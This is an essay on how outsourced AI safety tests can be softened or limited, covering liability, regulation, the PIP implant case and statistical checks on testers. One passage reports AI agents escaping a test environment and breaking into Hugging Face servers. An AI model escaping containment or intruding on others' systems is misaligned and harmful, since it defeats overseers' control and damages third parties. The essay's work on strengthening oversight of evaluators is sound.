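An outside tester often depends on the client's employees to learn what happened to a finding. An engineer may know that the team closed a ticket without changing anything, which the tester couldn't learn from the test logs.

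OpenAI's new safety program restricts conversations between its employees and outside assessors. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also criticized the lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

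The program began about a month after a dispute over what OpenAI's employees could share. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details of what they had done.

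The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

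The public record doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what information goes out, even to an evaluator it invited, but a company that wanted to punish candor could give the same reasons. The case also involves employees and a nonprofit, not a services firm, so it isn't evidence of how often vendors or their contacts face this kind of pressure.

It does show a risk that any client can reduce. If employees are unsure what they may tell an outside tester, the cautious ones will say very little, especially after colleagues have lost their jobs over it. The bank could give its engineers a short written list of what they may discuss with the vendor, including the status of every finding, and name someone who can answer questions within a day about anything not on the list.

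### Publishing a result without the attack

Some secrecy protects the public. An exact prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon is dangerous if someone who wants to build one finds it, and one that makes a bank's chatbot reveal balances is useful to thieves until the bank fixes the flaw. Publishing prompts can also spoil a test, because developers may train the next model on them, on purpose or by accident.

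The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) summarizes a proposal from the Canadian AI Safety Institute that addresses both problems. Under this proposal, evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, but withhold sensitive details such as hazardous datasets and insights into jailbreaks. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute adds that evaluators should specify which risks they tested for and the contexts to which the results apply.

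For the bank, that could mean telling customers that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 6 of 50 Hindi conversations about debt and illness, that the bank changed the chatbot's instructions on a certain date, and that an outside group found no failures in 300 new conversations. None of this would help an attacker much, so fear of attackers is a much less convincing reason for withholding the number of failures than for withholding the prompts. A client that withholds both may want to avoid bad publicity, which is understandable but doesn't protect anyone else.

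The lab that made the model may also need to know, and so may other banks that use it. Software companies have an established process for this. For example, OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers reporting flaws it finds in other companies' software to the people who maintain it. A vendor that tests chatbots for five banks may find the same fault in all five and realize that it comes from the model. Under a strict nondisclosure agreement with each bank, the vendor could not tell the lab, or even warn the fifth bank about a fault it had found at the first. The contract should let the vendor report such faults to the lab privately, without naming the bank.

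## Who answers when a tested system causes harm

Suppose the insulin finding never reaches the bank. The chatbot goes live, and a customer with diabetes follows its advice, cuts his dose and ends up in the hospital. The bank can demand an explanation from the vendor, the customer can sue, a regulator can investigate, and the public can ask what the test covered. The lab, the bank and the vendor owe different things to each of these parties.

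| Owed to | Lab | Deploying company | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party to the contract | What its terms of service promise the bank | Payment, plus the access it agreed to give | Testing with reasonable skill, with a limit on damages |
| Injured people, in court | Possibly damages, if the model was defective | Often damages, because it dealt with the customer | Usually nothing, unless a court finds that it owed them a duty of care |
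| Regulators | Duties under frontier AI laws | Duties under banking, consumer and privacy law | Usually nothing directly |
| The public | In some places, a report on its largest models | Usually nothing about its tests | Usually nothing, and its contract may forbid it to speak |

No court seems to have decided a claim against a company that tested an AI system for someone else. This section draws on AI laws, ordinary contract law and a long dispute over breast implants. The implant dispute is the most useful precedent, but it concerns a tester with a formal legal role.

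### What the vendor owes its client

Contracts for AI safety tests are private, but IT services contracts tend to protect the vendor with the same few clauses. A large client that already buys other work from the vendor may well order the test under its existing agreement, in which case those clauses would apply to the test too.

Under a typical "no warranty" clause, the vendor promises to work with reasonable skill but doesn't promise that it has found every flaw or that the chatbot is safe, which no tester could honestly promise. The bank therefore has to prove that the vendor tested carelessly, and a missed flaw alone doesn't prove that. A disclaimer in the report may add that the results apply only to the version and scope tested. Another common clause excludes indirect losses, such as business lost when customers leave the bank after reading about the case.

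An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. For example, a vendor may indemnify a bank against claims that the vendor's software infringes a copyright, but not against claims about harmful advice. The bank may also agree to pay the vendor's legal costs if a customer sues the vendor.

The cap on damages probably matters most. Suppose the vendor charged $120,000 for the test and the contract caps its liability at that fee. In the earlier example, about 240 customers a year got dangerous advice about insulin. If one in 20 were hospitalized and the bank paid each of them $150,000, the 12 claims would cost the bank $1.8 million. Even if the bank proved the vendor was careless, it would recover at most $120,000, or about 7 percent of what it paid.

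The result depends heavily on which fees the cap counts. If the same vendor runs the bank's software for $10 million a year, and the cap equals a year's fees for the whole account, the cap would be high enough to cover all 12 claims. A client should check which fees count before signing, since a clause that counts the whole account may differ from a narrower one by only a few words.

Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a liability cap. In the 1990s, the computer company ICL supplied St Albans council in England with software for administering a local tax. The software overstated the number of taxpayers, so the council set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was much larger than the council and had £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal agreed in 1996 but reduced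 the damages. A bank with its own lawyers would find it harder to argue that it had to accept the vendor's terms.

### Claims by injured people

The customer in the hospital never signed the testing contract, so its liability cap doesn't normally limit what he can claim. His difficulty is showing that the vendor owed him a legal duty.

The bank is easier to hold liable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The sum was small and the decision doesn't bind other courts, but other judges will probably also reject a company's attempt to blame its own chatbot.

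In such a case, a clean report from a respected vendor is some evidence that the bank took care. If the report rated the insulin problem critical and the bank launched without fixing it, the report is evidence that the bank didn't take care. A client worried about lawsuits therefore has its own reason to prefer mild wording, which adds to the other pressures to soften reports.

The lab may also have to pay damages under a revised EU product liability directive, which treats software as a product and lets injured people claim from its maker without proving negligence. The directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Vendors commonly sell testing and guardrails together, which may expose them to claims they probably wouldn't face for testing alone, because a vendor that builds a guardrail could count as the maker of a defective component.

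### What AI laws require of outside testers

The AI laws that deal most directly with outside testing bind the companies that develop the largest models. A lab that hires a vendor keeps all of its duties, and the vendor doesn't take them on.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes how to do this. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary, and following it doesn't prove that a lab has complied with the act.

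A lab that signs the code's safety chapter must have the model tested by independent outside evaluators as well as by its own staff. The lab can skip outside testing if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it looks for evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

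To count as independent, an evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the lab and must reach its conclusions free from the lab's control. The code doesn't specify how much income amounts to dependence. A firm that earns one modest fee from a lab could plausibly qualify, but it is much less clear whether Accenture would, given its other business with Anthropic. Under a narrow reading of "dependence", a global firm for which any single lab is a small customer would qualify, even if it had strong commercial reasons to please the lab.

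The code also suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of these risks. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that even prominent evaluators may get less time than the EU considers normal. It doesn't prove a breach, because the code lets the time vary with the method and each group did only part of the testing.

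If a model's involvement in an incident leads to serious harm to someone's health, the lab must send the authorities an initial report within 15 days of learning of that involvement, or within 10 days if someone dies. In the insulin case, the lab might never find out unless the bank tells it. The vendor has no reporting duty under the code, but its staff may get some protection if they speak up. The code lists, as one sign of a healthy risk culture, that a lab doesn't retaliate against anyone who tells authorities about serious risks they learned of through work for the lab. Read literally, that includes contractors.

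None of this covers the bank, because the code applies to models and not to the systems other companies build with them. The AI Act's separate rules for uses classified as high-risk, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, apply to the companies that supply or use the system. Most of those rules probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that only answers questions about accounts.

California and New York require less of labs on outside testing. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how much third-party evaluators were involved, according to DLA Piper (2025). A lab can comply by reporting that none were involved, and the law doesn't require any evaluators it does use to be independent. An earlier draft would have required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols.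 The California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis of that draft, explains that the audits would have begun in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement. The original act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the amended version requires only disclosure like California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The legislation tracker BillTrack50 says the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover companies that only use a model or build applications on it. It therefore doesn't apply to the bank or to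 a services firm that tests the bank's chatbot. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* predicts that safety advocates will keep pushing for audits in both states.

India, where many of the vendors are based, has no comparable statute. The government's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 are advisory and rely mainly on existing law. They favor grading liability by a company's function, the level of risk and whether the company took due care. A court or regulator that adopted this approach could hold a careless tester partly responsible, but the guidelines create no right to sue testers and don't require independent testing. Banking rules are stricter about outsourcing. The Reserve Bank of India's 2023 directions on outsourced IT services left a bank's board and senior management ultimately responsible for the outsourced work.

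The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let injured people sue the developers of defective AI systems and, in some cases, the companies that deploy them. The bill is not aimed at outside testers. But developers facing such lawsuits would have more reason to commission rigorous tests, and to try to recover any damages they paid from the firms that ran them.

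### What TÜV Rheinland checked, and what it didn't

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold breast implants worldwide. Before PIP could sell them in Europe, EU law required a "notified body", an inspection organization approved by a member state, to certify the company's work. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification group.

TÜV assessed PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking implants. It also examined the design file, which specified a medical silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. TÜV approved the quality system in 1997, renewed its approval three times, and returned periodically to check whether PIP was still following the system.

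From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. About 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands abroad had the implants, and more than 18,000 of those in France had them removed, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*.

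TÜV certified PIP's procedures and design but did not test what was inside the finished implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU’s New Approach* that TÜV carried out eight assessments between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never physically inspected an implant or audited PIP's business records. French accounts count 13 inspections between 1997 and 2010, and the French courts found that auditors had in fact checked PIP's purchasing department.

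### What the courts held

In Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. She lost in the first two courts. The appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty of care, because its job was to help the manufacturer bring a product to market. The court also thought that, even if TÜV had owed her a duty, the fraud was too sophisticated for it to have been expected to find.

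Germany's highest civil court then asked for an interpretation of the EU rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies were there to protect patients, but left it to each country's law to determine when patients could claim damages. Schmitt's claim failed in Germany later that year.

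French courts disagreed for about a decade over whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 and awarded 1,700 women €3,000 each as a first payment, while a Paris court found no proven fault in a separate case, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : le TGI de Paris écarte la responsabilité du certificateur* reports. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in 2018. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the court held that TÜV should have investigated further because it had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials.

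The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) settled the question of fault. In 2004, PIP bought no approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had kept its purchases of unapproved gel out of the purchasing database, but it hadn't falsified the entries for the approved NuSil gel, so anyone who compared those entries with the number of implants made could have seen that something was wrong. The court held that this obvious anomaly justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking NuSil about its deliveries would also have confirmed the problem.

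Verbruggen and van Leeuwen say instead that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as if it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. The disagreement matters because false invoices could easily have fooled a careful auditor, while a year with no purchases could not. The French courts' version is probably more reliable because they could draw on the findings of a criminal investigation.

TÜV's French subsidiary, which carried out inspections as a subcontractor, was also liable. According to a second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the subsidiary's auditors had noticed significant, recurring problems with sterilization and complaint handling, but played down their importance and recommended that PIP keep its certification. The subsidiary had also grown steadily closer to PIP, and two of its auditors had both inspected the company and managed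 the financial side of the certification. TÜV argued that such facts didn't show a lack of independence.

TÜV was at fault, but that didn't make it liable for all the harm. An appeal court had ordered it to compensate for harm dating back to April 2001, but the fraud began in late 2002, and the first audit that should have revealed the missing purchases was in November 2004. Thirteen years after the scandal broke, the Cour de cassation sent the question of compensation in that case to another court.

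### What the case suggests for AI testers

A narrow scope protected TÜV only while there was no sign of a problem. By analogy, a vendor whose contract covers only English has a good defense if the chatbot fails in Hindi and nobody at the vendor knew. Its defense is much weaker if a tester tried Hindi anyway and recorded the insulin advice in a spreadsheet, but a manager left it out because Hindi was outside the scope. In that case the vendor, like TÜV, has evidence of danger in its own files.

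The second French ruling is also directly relevant to softening. The subsidiary's auditors wrote down the problems they saw, but they were at fault for treating serious problems as minor ones and recommending approval, much as the account manager in the earlier example turned a critical finding into a medium one. A firm further down the chain can't assume that only the company named on the contract will have to answer for softened findings.

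But the two cases differ greatly. The law gave TÜV a role in protecting patients, and PIP couldn't sell its implants without a certificate. The bank can launch its chatbot without any outside test, and no statute gives the vendor a role in protecting the bank's customers. A court could therefore reason as the German appeal court did and find that the vendor worked only for its client.

Patients and surgeons also relied on the CE mark, the public sign that a product had met EU requirements. By contrast, the bank's customers never see the vendor's report. The vendor would come closer to TÜV's position if the bank displayed the vendor's completion certificate on the chatbot's page and people trusted the chatbot because of it.

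The facts were also simpler in the PIP case. Whether an implant contained the approved gel was a yes-or-no question, and someone had deliberately lied about it. A chatbot's flaws are mostly unintended, and experts can disagree about whether an answer is harmful, so a court would find it harder to decide what a competent tester should have noticed.

### Whether testers should be liable

Capping a vendor's liability gives it little reason to do expensive extra work. Suppose another $30,000 of testing would reduce the chance of the $1.8 million loss by 10 percentage points. This would prevent an expected loss of $180,000, so the testing is worthwhile for the bank and its customers. But a vendor whose liability stops at $120,000 saves at most $12,000, so it loses money by doing the work unless somebody pays for it. A tester's liability also matters when the maker of a product has gone bankrupt.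 PIP could not pay its victims, so they sought compensation from TÜV, along with PIP's insurer, doctors and clinics.

The case against liability is that a vendor can protect itself more cheaply by changing the contract than by testing better. If it fears a lawsuit over medical advice, it can exclude medical advice from the test. A duty that begins only when the tester has evidence of a problem adds to the incentive to test less, because less testing produces less evidence. Vendors would also have to buy insurance, and nonprofits and small security specialists might leave the market. The large services firms that remained often have the most other business to protect.

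Courts might also mistake bad luck for carelessness. If a flaw affects one prompt in a thousand, a competent test with 1,500 random prompts will miss it about 22 percent of the time (0.999^1500). A judge who has just heard that a man was hospitalized may find it hard to accept that a competent test could miss the flaw.

Nobody seems to have measured how AI testers respond to the threat of liability, so the size of these effects is unknown. The most sensible rule is probably to hold vendors liable without a cap for false statements about what they tested and for hiding or softening what they found, but not for honestly missing a flaw. This rule is close to the French court's reasoning in 2018, when TÜV's statement about what it had checked counted against it. Clients could write the rule into their contracts now, and they would learn something useful about any vendor that refused.

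That rule still wouldn't stop a vendor from checking very little. Someone else has to set a minimum scope, as the EU did for medical devices when it made unannounced audits compulsory after the PIP scandal. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's testing organizations, objects in *Medizinprodukte* to EU reform plans that it says would largely abolish those audits. Its members earn money from the audits, but compulsory audits also protect careful inspectors from losing work to competitors that offer to check less.

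## Checking whether an outsourced test can be relied on

Suppose a vendor reports that a bank's new chatbot has no critical problems. The chatbot may be safe, but the vendor may also have tested very little, or an account manager may have softened the worst finding. The report could read much the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, a reader needs other documents and preferably some independent testing.

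The numerical checks in this section come from statistics and other fields, and nobody seems to have published results from using them on an outsourced AI test. The reforms are mostly proposals, so the evidence on them consists of arguments, a few new laws and experience in other industries.

### The documents to ask for

A client can include a right to these documents in its contract, and a regulator may be able to demand them. Customers and journalists usually can't get them, but they can ask which ones exist.

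| Document | What to look for | What a gap may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of work and test plan | The harms, languages, users and version covered, and the date of any change | The client narrowed the scope, perhaps after seeing early results |
| Raw logs | Every attempt, with the tester's first rating | Nobody can check the counts, and some tests may never have happened |
| Staffing and hours | Who did the work, who employs them and how long they spent | Software or juniors did work that the report credits to experts |
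| All drafts | Findings that disappeared or became milder, and who asked for the change | Someone softened the report |
| Severity rules | A date before the first attack | Someone chose the rules after seeing which findings they would affect |
| Fix record | An owner, a change and a retest for each finding | A "mitigated" problem may still be there |
| The vendor's other income from the client | Fees for building, running or repairing systems | The vendor stood to lose more from a bad report than it earned from the test |

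A gap in the records is a reason to ask questions, since a small vendor may not keep its drafts, but a refusal to give access is more worrying. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, says that auditors, like financial auditors, should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid evaluation result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. If the bank never gave the vendor a Hindi version to test, for example, the report should say that the vendor couldn't assess the Hindi version.

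The client can check the staffing record the same way it checks a price quote. At five minutes per conversation, 40 hours of reading covers at most 480 of 1,500 conversations, so software must have judged the rest. The report should name that software. Sometimes it isn't clear who the tester was. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed published work on auditing AI systems built from several components, and over half of the documents had no explicit role for an auditor. But about two-thirds of the documents were concepts or proposals, so this is weak evidence about commercial practice.

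Raw logs can be genuine but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) distinguishes who could have altered a record from what the record covers. It cites a company that monitored public web addresses and found 74 records that ended exactly at its software's size limit. Even if nobody had altered those records, they might have covered only the start of each page. A test log should therefore state how many conversations the vendor started, how many it finished, and which ones it left out and why.

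The client should also keep its own copy of the test data. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits.

Comparing drafts takes some judgment, because clients have a legitimate reason to comment on them. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors if the auditor documents the company's comments. Changing "Tamil" to "Hindi" corrects an error if a tester mislabeled the language, but changing "12 percent" to "rare" softens the finding. Drafts also matter for public reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned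 about their trade secrets.

Comparing the test fee with everything else the client pays is a more useful check on a vendor's independence than the client's share of the vendor's revenue. If a bank pays a vendor $120,000 for a test and $10 million to run its software, the test is about 1 percent of the account. In other industries, according to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor typically counts as dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. Infosys takes in roughly $20 billion a year, so a client could pay it $1 billion and stay well below either limit.

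### Repeating a random part of the test

The bank can backcheck a vendor much as the researchers in Gujarat backchecked auditors. The earlier test of 1,500 prompts covered 10 harms in 5 languages, which gave 50 cells, one for each harm in each language. The bank picks a random 20 percent of the cells and has someone unconnected with the vendor check them.

Each misreported cell has an 80 percent chance of being left out of the sample. If the vendor misreported five cells, the chance that the sample misses all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, so the bank has about a 67 percent chance of catching at least one.

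| Cells misreported | Chance of catching at least one | Chance if the checker recognizes only half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 49% | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% |

These figures come from treating each cell as an independent draw. If the bank checks exactly 10 of the 50 cells, its chance of finding at least one misreported cell is slightly higher, at 69 percent if five are misreported and 92 percent if ten are.

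Backchecks are therefore good at exposing a vendor that misreports often but likely to miss a single altered result. The dangerous insulin advice in the earlier example would be one cell, and a 20 percent sample would miss it four times out of five. The bank should also check the cells where a failure would do the most harm. Kalkar and colleagues propose checking AI evaluators' work with a similar mixture of randomly selected jobs, high-stakes jobs and any that have drawn credible complaints. The vendor should know that someone may check its work, but not which part.

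The checker can reread the vendor's conversations or run the prompts again. Rereading shows whether the vendor rated the answers fairly, and random variation in the model's answers doesn't affect the check because the checker reads the same answers the vendor saw. Rereading ten cells means reading 300 conversations, which takes about 25 hours.

Running the prompts again can expose tests that never took place, but the chatbot may answer differently the second time. Suppose the vendor reported no failures in 30 attempts and the checker finds five in another 30. If the chatbot's failure rate hadn't changed, five failures across the two runs would all fall in the checker's run about 3 percent of the time. That is suspicious, but a bank that compares ten cells will sometimes see such a gap by chance, so it should reread the original conversations before accusing anyone.

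### Planting flaws to see what the team finds

A backcheck covers only what the vendor tested, so it is little help in finding flaws the vendor never looked for. To learn what the vendor misses, the bank can plant flaws in the test copy of its chatbot. An engineer might tell the chatbot to quote the wrong overdraft fee in Tamil, or might switch off the guardrail for one type of question. Only the bank's risk department has the list of planted flaws, and it makes sure someone removes them all before launch.

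Suppose the bank plants 20 flaws and the vendor finds 14 of them, or 70 percent. The vendor also finds 35 real flaws. If the vendor is equally good at finding both kinds, the chatbot has about 50 real flaws (35 ÷ 0.7), of which about 15 remain unfound. This estimate is rough because only 20 flaws were planted. The vendor's true detection rate could be from about 46 to 88 percent, which would put the total number of real flaws between about 40 and 77.

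The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange. An engineer tends to plant flaws that are easy to describe, such as a wrong fee, whereas a real flaw may appear only after ten messages about debt and illness. If there are 100 real flaws, a vendor that finds 70 percent of the planted ones might find only 35 percent of the real ones, leaving 65. The method is therefore more reliable as a minimum standard than as an estimate of how many flaws remain, since a vendor that misses half of a set of easy flaws has not tested well.

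Planted flaws can also reveal whether a report understates what testers found, because the bank knows how serious each flaw is. If the logs show that a tester found a critical planted flaw, but the report calls it minor or leaves it out, the problem arose in the editing.

Kalkar and colleagues recommend a version of this for certifying evaluators. Following forensic laboratories, which test their analysts' skill, they suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. The nearest example in AI is from Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, its researchers used "auditing games", in which they know in advance what is wrong with a model, to evaluate three AI agents that search models for problems. Anthropic was scoring software rather than a vendor's staff, but a client could score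 a human team the same way.

### Estimating what two vendors both missed

A bank with a larger budget can hire two vendors to test the same system separately, then use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many problems both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by counting how many fish from a first catch turn up again in a second.

Suppose the first vendor finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second vendor found 12 of the first vendor's 40 flaws, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws, the total is 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12). The two vendors found 58 different flaws between them (40 + 30 − 12), which leaves about 42 that neither found.

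The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. The total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130, by a standard approximation. The estimate also depends on someone judging when two findings are the same flaw, which is often debatable for a chatbot. If a reviewer with a looser standard matched 15 pairs instead of 12, the estimated total would fall to 80, with 25 flaws undiscovered.

Shared methods cause a worse error, because they increase the overlap between the vendors' findings and make the search look more complete than it is. Suppose the chatbot has 100 flaws, but both vendors use the same scripts, which can reach only 50 of them. The vendors again find 40 and 30. Because both are searching the same 50 flaws, about 24 appear on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 50 (40 × 30 ÷ 24). The vendors have found 46 different flaws, so the bank concludes that about four remain. The actual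 number is 54, including all 50 that the scripts could not reach.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for this effect. They apply it to an AI auditor and the system it audits, but it works equally well for two teams. If the teams miss a flaw with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

One of the vendors above misses 60 percent of the flaws and the other misses 70 percent. If their misses are uncorrelated, 42 percent of the flaws are missed by both. If the correlation is 0.5, that share rises to about 53 percent, which is close to the result in the example with shared scripts.

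Adding more testers of the same kind helps little. By a related formula, *n* reviewers whose errors have correlation *ρ* are equivalent to only *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of reviewers is equivalent to more than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. A vendor's panel of AI graders may therefore provide much less checking than its size suggests, especially if the graders come from the same model family as the chatbot.

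Even teams that share nothing tend to miss the same flaws, because some flaws are hard for anyone to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson studied 27 versions of a program, all written independently from one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. The estimate of 42 unfound flaws is therefore probably too low, even when the vendors use different scripts. It would be too high if the vendors had specialized, say with one testing mostly in Hindi and the other in English, because they would rarely find the same flaw.

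The bank should ask both vendors which prompt collections, attack tools and AI graders they used. If hiring two vendors for the whole job costs too much, it can hire the second for the riskiest part and limit the estimate to that part.

### Who the proposed reforms would cover

Most clients will never run these checks, and readers of a public report can't. Several reforms proposed in 2025 and 2026 would either have someone else check the testers or change who hires them.

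American legislators are adopting the idea of independent verification organizations, expert bodies that the government licenses to check AI systems, but the new laws differ widely in what they require. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets testing organizations earn an official designation but doesn't require any company to hire one. Connecticut is setting up a pilot with up to five such organizations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Illinois will require developers of the largest models to get an annual independent audit from 2028.

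Most of these measures concern labs and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent checks should also cover companies that deploy AI, depending on how much harm each use could do. They would have a model checked when it screens job applicants, but perhaps not when it drafts emails. Under that approach, a bank's chatbot might need an outside check if it advised people in debt.

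For now, pressure on deploying companies is more likely to come from the people they do business with. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* says investors are asking for evidence of assurance (checks that an AI system can be trusted), insurers consider it when deciding on coverage, and buyers are starting to write it into contracts. techUK is a trade association whose members include firms that could sell such checks.

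### Accreditation

In accreditation, an official body confirms that a testing organization is competent. This is meant to guard against testers who lack skill or a consistent method. Brundage and colleagues want several levels of certificate, with specialties such as cybersecurity, while Kalkar and colleagues would limit each approval to one type of work. Under the Kalkar proposal, an organization approved to test AI tutors would need separate approval to test a company's cyber defenses.

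The main objection to formal certification or accreditation is that it is too early. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compares three ways to improve the quality of AI testing and related services: certifying the people, certifying their methods and accrediting their firms. The government prefers to start with the people, because there are too few technical standards for judging firms, and certifying methods now could imply that experts agree when they don't. Certifying methods would also be slow. In cybersecurity, one such certification takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have skipped it because of the cost. The government thinks it is too early even for a regulated profession, so it is starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills that testers need. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads that work, according to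 techUK.

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says that the right mix of outside assessments depends on the model, its use and the developer's expertise. It treats standards as a longer-term matter.

A certificate may also cover less than a reader assumes. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is working on accreditation for organizations that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's procedures for managing its AI. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's procedures, but the implants still contained the wrong gel.

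Accreditation does little to stop testers from softening their findings unless someone inspects the finished work. The auditors in Gujarat were well qualified but still misreported. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government backing that could revoke a tester's approval. One of its methods would be to have a separate auditor with the same access repeat an audit, which would be expensive but could be done for a small random sample.

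Accreditation could also exclude many IT services firms. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, and Kalkar and colleagues say that an approved tester should not sell repairs or advice to the companies it evaluates. Under that rule, an Indian services firm could not test a chatbot for a bank that also paid it for advice on AI. The firms would have good reason to object, and so would clients who like buying everything from one supplier. Many of the people behind the two papers work for organizations that evaluate AI and could gain business from such rules.

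### Pooled funding and assigned testers

Accreditation leaves a company free to choose the most lenient approved tester. Kalkar and colleagues propose removing that choice. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the testers. Testers would bid by submitting a test plan, and a committee would compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. A company could object to a tester with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but could not pick a replacement.

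The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the tester found. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original tester could veto. Repeat tests would then be a normal expense rather than something a suspicious client has to justify.

According to J-PAL, Gujarat has assigned pollution auditors at random across the state since 2015, so a government can run such a system. Vendors may also accept it if the pay is good. In both years of the experiment, more auditors volunteered for assigned work than Duflo and colleagues needed, probably because the fees were at the high end of the market. But purely random assignment would often send the wrong team to test an AI system. Any certified team could measure a smokestack, while testing a lending chatbot in Bengali takes people who know both lending and Bengali.

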